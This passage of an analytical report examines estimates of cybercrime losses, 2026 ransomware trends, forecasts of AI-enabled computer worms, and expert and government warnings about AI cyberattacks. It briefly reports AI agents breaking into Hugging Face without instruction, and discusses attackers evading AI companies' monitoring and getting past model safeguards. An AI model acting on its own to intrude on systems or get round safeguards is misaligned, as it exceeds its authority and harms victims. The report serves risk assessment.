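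- 43% × 16% × £8,260 ≈ £568, or about $726 per business
- $726 × 3 × 1.43 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector and the factor of 32 scales Britain up to the world, both in proportion to economic output. The factor of 3 is Lukosiute and colleagues' guess at how much other incidents add, because the survey covered only the cost of each business's worst incident. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the total would be about $60 billion. Businesses that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average, and if all of these had been as costly as the worst, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues thought the truth was much closer to the low end, which is plausible because a few bad incidents usually account for most of the cost.

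The estimate for individuals is at least as fragile. The American survey found an average loss of $49 per adult from six kinds of crime. Card and bank fraud accounted for $38 of this, and only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 110 people, had lost money that way. To account for other kinds of crime, Lukosiute and colleagues divided the losses from these six by their share of all cybercrime. Their table gives this share as 14% for 2024, but the formula beside it uses an older figure, 30%. Using 14% would raise the result from about $207 billion to about $444 billion, and the overall estimate to roughly $740 billion. That is still inside their interval, so the interval deserves more attention than the central figure.

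A review of 27 estimates of cybercrime losses found that they ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. The estimates differ partly because they define losses differently, since one may count only ransom payments and another may include lost sales. They also depend heavily on assumptions about unreported crime. Scaling the FBI's 2024 total of reported losses up to the whole world gives $630 billion if victims report 10% of losses, but $70 billion if they report 90%.

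The estimates in the trillions mostly measure something other than actual losses. In 2018 RAND built three models, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two calculated what businesses could lose if attackers succeeded everywhere, without considering how likely that was. The second treated all assets as exposed, including cornfields. The third took about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and assumed that every company in the same industry lost a similar share of its revenue. People often cite these figures as actual losses, which RAND had not set out to measure. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish large numbers, and some do not explain how they got them.

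Halstead argued in 2025 that cyberattacks had not done very much damage, but was discussing single large attacks, so the $500 billion estimate contradicts this less than it seems to. Even the most expensive of those attacks did about $10 billion of damage, so most of the total must come from a huge number of smaller crimes.

Because total losses are so large, even a modest increase caused by AI would do serious harm. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, around the level that some AI companies have used to define catastrophic harm. An increase of 0.2% would add $1 billion, the threshold in a California law on AI safety. Lukosiute and colleagues concluded that existing data could not reveal such changes.

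### Ransomware and extortion in 2026

Counts of ransomware attacks are available sooner than estimates of losses. *Attackers Will Go After What Companies Already Trust, ZeroFox’s 2027 Forecast Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that ZeroFox, which sells information about cyber threats, counted about 718 ransomware and extortion incidents a month through October 2026, up 25% from about 573 a month in 2025. By the end of October, the year's count had already passed the total for 2025. The third quarter had at least 2,381 incidents, the most on record for any quarter.

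A second company, GuidePoint Security, also recorded its highest quarterly count, 2,760 victims. A third, Zscaler, found a 3% fall over the year to March 2026, before the summer's increase. Both companies count the victims listed on criminals' websites. These counts are quick to produce, but criminals can exaggerate, and a victim who pays promptly may never be listed.

The FBI's official count of complaints runs only to 2025. Ransomware complaints rose by 12% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, so the 2026 increase looks faster, if the 2026 count is comparable with the FBI's.

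The record quarter came as attackers were starting to use AI agents against large numbers of targets, but this is weak evidence that AI caused it. ZeroFox attributed the growth to a larger number of active groups. AI may have helped some of them get started, but stolen passwords, leaked tools or the break-up of older gangs could have done so too. More incidents also don't necessarily bring criminals proportionally more money. GuidePoint found that fewer of its clients were paying ransoms, but those who did paid more.

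### Why the totals don't reveal AI's share

Reported losses were already rising before criminals had useful AI. In the FBI's data, they grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. Growth has been slower since then, but this doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because growth might have slowed more without it.

The FBI has no earlier figures to compare with its count of complaints marked as involving AI, and its older categories may not be consistent over time. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about phishing and similar deception fell by about a third, but those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years, so part of the shift probably reflects changes in who reported or how the FBI sorted complaints.

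Cybercrime losses grew by between 21% and 33% a year over the past three years. If the 2026 total would attract attention only by growing more than 33%, to above $27.8 billion, then AI could add to losses without anyone noticing as long as the total stayed below that rough threshold.

- If losses would otherwise have grown by 26%, to $26.3 billion, AI could add $1.5 billion before the total stood out.
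- If they would otherwise have grown by 21%, to $25.3 billion, AI could add $2.5 billion.

AI's addition here means any effect on losses beyond what AI was already contributing to the trend. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, $1.5 billion in the FBI's figures would represent about $15 billion in actual American losses. A total above $27.8 billion would still be weak evidence of an addition from AI, since losses grew by 64% in 2021, when AI contributed little.

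The series is even less informative about hacking. If AI doubled all the losses in the five cyber-threat categories, that would add $518 million to the total and only 2.5 percentage points to its growth rate, which is too small to notice among the fraud losses. Looking at those categories alone would help, but their losses fell by 38% in 2024 and rose by 25% in 2025, so an increase would have to be large or last several years to be convincing. Forecasts of the FBI's total are therefore a poor test of what people expect from AI.

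Repeating the same survey every year would be more useful than a better estimate of the global total, because many of the errors would stay the same and cancel out in comparisons between years. The British government already does this, but fewer than 80 large businesses gave it cost figures in 2025, so a few expensive incidents could change the average a lot. Lukosiute and colleagues suggested also tracking criminals' discussions of AI, the number of people scam operations employ, and traces of AI in malware. They also suggested asking a standing panel of experts to judge the evidence together.

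### How long outsiders will be able to see AI use

Those indicators depend on people outside criminal groups being able to tell when an attacker has used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay in the newsletter Attack Surface, examines six sources of information and argues that several may get worse.

AI companies' records are the clearest source because they show exactly what a user asked a model to do. These records become less useful once attackers can run an open-weight model that is good enough for the job, or if stricter safeguards drive attackers away from commercial models. Attackers can also split the work between several companies' models, so no company sees the whole attack.

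The traces an attacker leaves behind often don't show whether a person or a model did the work. Very fast activity may suggest AI, but an attacker can slow it down. Many victims never investigate closely enough to find out, and most don't publish what they learn. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to the police.

Criminal forums show which tools people want and what they think of them, though skilled attackers rarely discuss their work there. One study of conversations from the first half of 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness, but their opinions have probably changed since. Free hacking tools that use AI show only the minimum that attackers can do, because better tools may be private.

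The essay is more optimistic about the last two sources, tests of models and defenders' experience with the models. These should still show roughly what AI can do if testers can keep making harder tests, but they don't show how often criminals use AI.

The cases of 2026 support the essay's concern about real attacks. Fagerland could watch the campaign against online shops only because the hacker had left a control panel open, and Dream learned about the Taiwan operation by recovering the attackers' files. Anthropic's records revealed the 2025 espionage campaign. Outsiders have therefore relied heavily on careless attackers and on AI companies willing to publish. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, now gives attackers a strong alternative to commercial models. If fewer AI attacks become public in 2027, it may be because attackers have become harder to observe.

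The essay proposes that governments create an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others could combine what they know. This would help against attacks that are spread across several companies' services, but much less against attacks that use a model running on a criminal's own computer.

### Faster and cheaper, or something new?

The known attacks provide some evidence about what AI changes, even without a figure for its share of losses. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) after the Mythos Preview announcement, Jiwon Lim argued that AI was mainly making familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people. Lim thought that defenders who worried about AI-built zero-days while neglecting ordinary attacks were preparing for the wrong threat.

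Lim had reasonable evidence for this. The security firm CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, but most of those attacks relied on existing methods. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on ordinary ones. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, one operator used AI to work much faster but still directed every stage.

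The argument's claim about methods has held up fairly well. The agents that attacked online shops mostly used methods that human hackers already used, and each attempt cost about $4. Recorded Future thought most of the techniques used against Hugging Face were also familiar, although those agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited almost none of the published flaws credited to Anthropic.

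Lim's claim that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" was out of date within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, and by October a hacker with a few lines of instructions had breached more than 100 companies. Hinton lists other cases, including one operator whose agents compromised at least 27 online retailers in six days. That case may overlap with the 25 companies in Gambit Security's September report. Anthropic described a Russian state-linked group whose agents checked whether defenders had detected its malware and rebuilt it if they had. Attackers have long done this by hand, but an agent that does it continuously leaves defenders less time to benefit from each detection.

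It is less clear which attackers gain most. CrowdStrike, which Lim cites, expected moderately skilled groups to gain most because they can spot and correct a model's mistakes. ZeroFox expects the least skilled attackers to benefit most in 2027. The campaign against shops fits CrowdStrike's view slightly better, since someone had to set up and automate the system. But free programs such as Cairn now do much of that work, and models make fewer mistakes than they did in 2025.

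Evidence on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws is thinner. CSIS reports that attackers start scanning for a flaw within minutes of its announcement. But ordinary software can scan this quickly too, and attackers who scan for a flaw don't always break in. ZeroFox predicts that the time from announcement to widespread exploitation will fall to hours.

Criminal market prices might also show whether break-ins are getting cheaper. ZeroFox found that basic access to a company's network cost about $1,427 in early 2023 but less than $500 in the third quarter of 2026. AI may have contributed, but the comparison starts well before AI agents could break into networks, and many sellers have moved to private channels where ZeroFox cannot see their prices.

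Lim was arguing against alarm over hypothetical attacks, but familiar attacks can still cause enormous losses if they become cheap enough to carry out. The 20% increase in GovAI's calculation, which would add $100 billion a year, would not require any new techniques.

### Has an AI attack caused $1 billion in damage?

None of the best-documented attacks run by AI has known losses close to $1 billion. The ransom demands in the 2025 extortion case totaled less than $10 million. The criminals in Gambit's September report took at least 600,000 card records, and losses would have to average about $1,700 per record to reach $1 billion. Even the combined losses from all 2025 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI were below $1 billion.

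The only operation above $1 billion that CSIS connects with AI is North Korea's theft of about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Lim attributes it to a scheme in which North Koreans used AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names, but the total probably includes much more than that scheme. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which would be about three-quarters of the year's total. CSIS gives no evidence that AI was important to that theft, and North Korea was stealing cryptocurrency on a large scale long before these AI tools existed.

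Losses of more than $1 billion from espionage are harder to rule out. Nobody has published a value for what the Chinese group took in 2025, or for any secrets lost in the suspected breaches of US government agencies in 2026. Either could be worth more than that to the governments involved, but the FBI's total and GovAI's estimate would not include such losses.

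## A forecast of computer worms, tested by events

Most cybercrime losses come from a huge number of fairly small crimes, but a single computer worm could do billions of dollars of damage within days. Because a worm spreads by itself, it could destroy Marlow's order system even if the attacker had never heard of Marlow.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much AI could add to the risk from worms. They considered only worms that damage data, such as NotPetya, and counted only economic harm. They surveyed experts and forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in July 2026. By then, some of the forecasts looked out of date because of Mythos Preview.

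### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two main precedents date from 2017. WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released to raise money, infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours on 12 May. NotPetya, which Russian state hackers aimed at Ukraine on 27 June, infected about 670,000. It also spread to foreign companies that had computers in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage and WannaCry about $1 billion. The NotPetya figure has better support. Economists added the $1.8 billion in losses that eight large companies reported to an estimated $7.3 billion lost by those companies' customers. Their total leaves out Ukrainian companies, which makes it too low, but it also doesn't subtract the business that rivals gained. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national economy,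 gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti had to extrapolate from the losses of England's National Health Service, and they thought anything from $1 billion to $4 billion was credible.

Both worms could have done much more harm. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a security researcher triggered within hours, and NotPetya's creators had designed it to stay mostly within Ukraine. Microsoft had also released a fix about two months before WannaCry and three months before NotPetya, so many computers were already safe. Simple worst-case extrapolations ranged from tens of billions to trillions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti gave more weight to scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, which put the damage from a similar worm at $85 billion to $193 billion. They settled on a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today, when defences are better than in 2017.

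### Why exploits may be the bottleneck

Worms used to be much easier to make. Of the 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023 in the data that Halstead and Righetti used, 13 appeared before 2005, and hobbyists or lone professionals probably made most of those. By one estimate, ILOVEYOU, which infected around 50 million computers in 2000, took one person two weeks to make. Better email filters and automatic updates then made worms much harder to build. The only worms in the data since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya.

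In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They included what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, one that takes control of a computer remotely, gains at least an administrator's powers, needs no action by the victim and works on software running on more than 10 million machines. WannaCry followed within a month and NotPetya within eleven weeks.

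Halstead and Righetti argue that building an elite exploit is harder than all the other work on a worm combined. NSA analysts spent nearly a year on the main exploit used in both attacks, while the component that encrypts or wipes a victim's files now sells for about $1,000. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If the tens of thousands of professional hackers who work alone could build such exploits, competition would have pushed the price down.

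The history supports this argument less strongly than it first appears to, because two attacks that followed the same leak are close to a single observation. The leak may also have changed attackers' incentives more than their abilities. Russia could probably already build elite exploits, but may have preferred to save them for spying rather than use one up on a worm.

Although anyone could get the leaked exploit, no lone hacker seems to have made a comparably damaging worm before most computers had the fix. Even WannaCry, which state hackers made, had serious errors in its code. Turning an exploit into a damaging worm evidently takes some skill, so an AI that built only the exploit might not be enough for a lone hacker to make one.

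### From attackers to damage

The risk model is a chain of three factors:

expected annual damage = chance that attackers are able × chance that one is willing × damage

Halstead and Righetti estimated the first two factors for five classes of attacker, assuming no further improvement in AI. They estimated ability separately for building the exploit and for doing the rest of the work, with a year of effort for each. The table gives their median estimates, and the last column is the product of the other figures in each row.

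| Attacker | Can build the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | about 0% |
| Lone professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The chance of at least one attack is about 4.2% a year, calculated as 1 minus the chance that no class of attacker attacks. If a worm would do $40 billion of damage, which is near the middle of the $10 billion to $150 billion range on a logarithmic scale, the expected damage is $1.7 billion a year. States account for nearly all of it, because lone hackers are willing to attack but lack the ability.

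That 4.2% is low by historical standards. Two major worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 imply a chance of about 12% a year, or 6% if they count as one event because both relied on the same leak.

Halstead and Righetti then asked what would change if a study found that frontier models let 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers build elite exploits with three months of full-time work. They had in mind someone broadly competent in security, with a budget of up to $10,000, who corresponds to the lone professional in the table. They also assumed the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

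For a lone professional, the chance of an attack changes as follows:

- Without the condition: 0.1% × 8% × 85% ≈ 0.007%
- With the condition: 25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%
- With the condition, if AI also raised the chance of managing the rest of the work to 50%: 25% × 50% × 85% ≈ 10.6%

The condition makes an attack by a lone professional about 250 times as likely, but the total chance rises only from 4.2% to 5.8%, and the expected damage from $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If AI also helped with the rest of the work, the total chance would be about 14% and the expected damage $5.8 billion. This extra help is plausible because both tasks depend on general coding ability. In Halstead and Righetti's simulations, which also allowed for AI's effect on other attackers, expected damage rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

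The model may understate the effect on lone hackers because it treats each class almost as if it were one attacker. Survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers. If 20 of them were willing to attack and each had a 2% chance of being able to (25% × 8%), there would be a 33% chance that at least one was able to, but the model would give 2%. Halstead and Righetti wrote that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

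### What the survey found

The pair worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, included 13 superforecasters and eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 13 superforecasters and four experts. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report, so they may not be typical of the field.

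In the first wave, respondents estimated the risk for 2026 directly, with and without the condition.

| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, without the condition | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance, with the condition | 41% | 15% |
| Expected annual damage from all such worms, without the condition | $15 billion | $10 billion |
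| The same damage, with the condition | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and Halstead and Righetti describe the increase in expected damage as two- to fivefold. These ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts because they found the starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. Data-damaging worms had done on the order of $1 billion of damage a year between 2009 and 2025.

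Very unlikely disasters may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected annual figure. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one, but that difference can change the expected figure by billions of dollars.

Respondents disagreed more about who would attack. In the second wave, the medians for lone hackers' willingness to attack were all at least 85%, but the medians for organised groups varied widely.

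| Chance that at least one would be willing | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti gave low figures for criminal groups because such groups could have released very destructive worms in the past but had not. Widespread damage attracts the police, and negotiating thousands of small ransoms is hard work. North Korea's WannaCry accounts received only about $250,000, far less than the country has made from targeted thefts. But a terrorist group might not care about arrest, and WannaCry shows that at least one state was once willing to release such a worm. Halstead and Righetti had little confidence in their figures for groups and states.

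Forecasters also disagreed about who had the skill to build an elite exploit. The median superforecaster gave a team of ten a 25% chance of being able to build one, while the median expert gave it 1%. For states such as North Korea and Iran, some experts put the chance at 1–5% and several others at more than 50%.

These disagreements affect how much a tool for lone hackers would matter. Multiplying the experts' median estimates through the same chain gives a 38% chance of a worm each year without any progress in AI, with nearly all of that risk coming from states. The figure is rough and based on only four people, but if it is right, lone hackers could add relatively little. If states are much less willing, as the pair estimated, lone hackers could become the main source of risk.

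The experts in the first wave nevertheless expected the condition to more than triple the chance of a $10 billion worm. One reason respondents gave was that models able to help lone hackers this much would probably help criminal groups and states too.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

Respondents also considered two alternatives to releasing an open-weight model without safeguards. One was a closed model with strong safeguards. In the other, selected defenders had unrestricted access for four months before the developer released the weights.

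The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed about how much. Respondents generally expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, since more capable ones could bypass the safeguards or steal the model. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, and some thought the later open release would cancel out much of the benefit.

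Defenders then got a head start similar to the one in the survey. Selected defenders had Mythos Preview from April 2026, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about as good at building exploits, followed in late August. The head start was slightly longer than the survey's four months, and Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, compared with seven in the survey question. But a competitor's model ended the head start, so Anthropic could not have extended it by holding back its own model for longer.

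A head start helps more against worms when people install fixes quickly. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that, for widely used software, users install 90% of fixes within two weeks to three months. But WannaCry infected 230,000 computers two months after Microsoft released the fix, so a worm can still do a lot of damage through computers without the fix.

### Has AI met the condition?

In the first wave, respondents also forecast when AI would meet the condition. The median is 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters in the report's summary, but 2032 and 2030 in a later section. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than a year after these forecasts. Halstead and Righetti wrote that the dates "now appear conservative", meaning probably too late.

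In July 2026 the pair still held that AI had not met the condition, mainly because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of the model without strong safeguards. They also noted that none of the exploits Anthropic described had all four features of an elite exploit. One took full control of machines running the operating system FreeBSD without any action by the user, but too few machines run it for the exploit to count. Others gave an attacker full control of Windows, but only after the attacker had got in some other way.

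In addition, these results had come from expert teams with very large computing budgets, while the condition concerns lone hackers with modest means. This reason was weaker, because Anthropic had described engineers without security training getting a working exploit overnight.

Halstead and Righetti added that they could not rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview but without safeguards would meet the condition. GLM-5.3 is now more or less such a model, because its safeguards are easy to get past. The argument from restricted access therefore no longer holds.

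The argument from missing features is still reasonable, because a model can build many useful exploits without producing an elite one. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built for Epoch AI probably aren't elite, since a browser exploit normally requires the victim to visit a web page. In a preliminary analysis of 287 zero-days that attackers had used since 2020, Halstead and Righetti found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025. They could attribute none of them to a hobbyist or a lone professional.

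The condition also refers to a study of what lone hackers can do, and nobody appears to have published one that tests for elite exploits. AI may have met the condition by December 2026, but there is too little public evidence to confirm it. If a study confirmed it this year, the median superforecaster's forecast would have been at least three years too late and the median expert's at least five.

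Events so far have tested the forecast's dates much more than its damage estimates. None of the 2026 attacks described so far was a data-damaging worm, but the median superforecaster gave an 85% chance that the year would pass without a $10 billion one even with the condition met, and about 95% without the condition. One year without such a worm is too little evidence to tell such similar probabilities apart, and attackers could download GLM-5.3 for only the last four months of that year.

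The condition may also be the wrong one to watch, because Halstead and Righetti left out worms that use AI to change their own code after release. They warned that these might become feasible before AI could build elite exploits. In June, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that researchers had made a prototype that learns as it spreads. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page, 2026) described a cheap AI worm that can move between devices without human guidance, but noted that not all experts saw cause for panic.

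In October, Anthropic warned that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart gadgets, according to eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). A prototype shows that such a worm is possible, but it is weak evidence of how far one would spread against real defences.

### Worms compared with other attacks

SaferAI, a research group, took a broader approach in December 2025. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure, and links the risk from each to AI's scores on two tests of hacking ability. For one scenario, nine experts estimated how each factor in the risk model would change as the scores rose. The researchers also had language models simulate experts to produce estimates for many scenarios.

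The AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more. They also found no single main source of the increase, such as more attackers or more damage per attack.

Linking risk to test scores lets anyone update the estimates when a new model appears. The worm survey had no such link, so its dates could not be adjusted for Mythos Preview. But SaferAI's estimates stop changing once a model can solve every task in the tests, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench. The language models also tended to predict smaller increases in risk than the human experts, and the researchers advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

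In another GovAI report from July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe examined whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, which was roughly equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

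A $100 billion worm, by contrast, would cost only about ten times as much as NotPetya did. Halstead and Righetti chose to study worms partly because one fairly narrow advance in AI might make them much easier to build, whereas attacks on critical infrastructure require a much wider range of skills. This fits Halstead's scepticism in 2025, which was mainly about infrastructure. But the difference in precedents does not show how likely either disaster is. Past attacks on power grids may have been small partly because the states capable of larger ones had reasons to hold back, and those reasons could disappear in a war.

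## How expert predictions changed in 2026

Within a year, AI had advanced faster than the worm survey's dates implied. Several other groups published forecasts or warnings about AI and cyberattacks in 2026, and most expected capable attackers sooner than experts had in 2025. They disagreed much more about how likely a disaster was.

### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Respondents therefore knew about Mythos Preview, but not about the intrusion at Hugging Face or the attacks that became public from August.

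They forecast the losses that victims would report to the FBI in two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 would be only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The last row of the table shows what the losses would be if they kept growing at their average rate from 2022 to 2025.

| Scenario | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Yearly growth from 2025 |
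|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress (median expert) | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| Rapid AI progress (median expert) | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |
| Recent growth continues | $26 billion | $42 billion | $86 billion | 27% |

The growth rates come from these calculations:

- Slow progress: (46 ÷ 20.9)^(1/6) ≈ 1.14
- Rapid progress: (70 ÷ 20.9)^(1/6) ≈ 1.22
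- 2022 to 2025: (20.9 ÷ 10.3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.27

The median expert thus expected percentage growth to slow even if AI advanced rapidly. This may have more to do with how people extend a trend than with optimism about AI. Losses rose by $4.1 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in 2025. Adding $4.2 billion every year would bring annual losses to $46 billion in 2031, the same as the forecast for slow AI progress, while extending the percentage growth would bring them to $86 billion. That $40 billion gap is larger than the $24 billion gap between the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

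In the rapid scenario, most of the acceleration comes early, with losses growing by 48% in 2026, then by 27% a year until 2028 and 12% a year after that. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in this scenario would reach $93 billion or more by 2031, which would require growth of about 28% a year.

These forecasts are mainly about scams. Many respondents expected deception to drive future losses, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Fraud already makes up most of the FBI's total. The $70 billion forecast could therefore be right even if AI gives little help to people who break into networks.

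The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the general public gave 35%. If such an event did happen, both experts and superforecasters thought there was a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough idea of the nearer risk:

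- By 2031: 62% × 25% ≈ 16% for experts, and 70% × 25% ≈ 18% for superforecasters
- By 2035: 62% × 50% = 31% for experts, and 70% × 50% = 35% for superforecasters

The 50-death threshold is much lower than the $100 billion one, since a single plane crash can kill 50 people and $100 billion is ten times the damage from NotPetya. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The median expert would therefore presumably have put the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack well below 62%.

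The median expert on the panel also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute decided that this did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

The Forecasting Research Institute said its next survey would cover the benefits of AI. Nobody appears to have asked the panel about cybercrime again since the summer's attacks.

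### A study of 272 experts

Another group of experts gave higher estimates of the risk, although most of the difference could be due to the questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They answered in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

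For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The category that combined weapons and cyberattacks was among the five most severe. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk.

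That figure also covers biological and autonomous weapons, so it isn't a forecast about hacking alone. It is also unclear what would have to happen for losses to count. If total losses over five years count, AI-assisted cybercrime would need to add only $20 billion a year to reach $100 billion, which is 4% of GovAI's estimate of what cybercrime already costs annually. A 10% chance would be a rather low estimate for that, but a high one for a single attack costing $100 billion.

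The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if the practical steps were taken. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, there would be a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The categories overlap heavily, so the combined chance would be lower. But LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths, which suggests that people give higher numbers when they rate many risks one at a time.

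Saeri and colleagues described their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also reported averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while LEAP reported medians. The study is better evidence of how experts ranked the dangers of AI in 2025, with cyberattacks already among the main ones, than of how likely a disaster is.

### What governments warned about

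On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

They gave no probabilities and did not say what would count as a transformation, so it will be hard to judge whether the warning was right. They advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches sooner, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach important systems and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that this advice was not new.

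The NCSC's warnings are more useful for tracking how expectations changed, because it has made predictions since before 2025. In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques. In May 2025, it thought it highly likely that AI tools for intrusion would spread to more states and other groups. Both judgements have been largely accurate so far.

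By November 2026 the NCSC's warnings were much more urgent. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne thought the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, not from new methods. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, similarly predicted that attackers would become faster and more efficient but keep the same goals.

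In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Even a weak attempt might fulfil this prediction. AI agents had reportedly already scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency in July. A stricter test would be whether an attack had interrupted a service that people rely on.

On 1 December, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the agency called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and wanted technical staff to install patches within hours. Few organisations can do this, and hospitals take more than a year on average.

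### Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate

Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, is managing its money assuming a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. Its researchers explained why on 13 November in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026).

They built their own record of cyber incidents from news reports, company filings and other public disclosures, and adjusted it for late reporting. They found rapid growth in the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI. The number of zero-days attackers were using had roughly doubled since the release of the first open-weight models with strong hacking skills. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from a month to 11 days.

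These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they are not enough to support a one-in-three chance of a destabilised economy. That estimate also depends on how damage is distributed across incidents, and the largest attack on record, NotPetya, did not destabilise the world economy. Attar and Habib left the possible impacts to a later article, so it is unclear how much damage they would count as destabilising.

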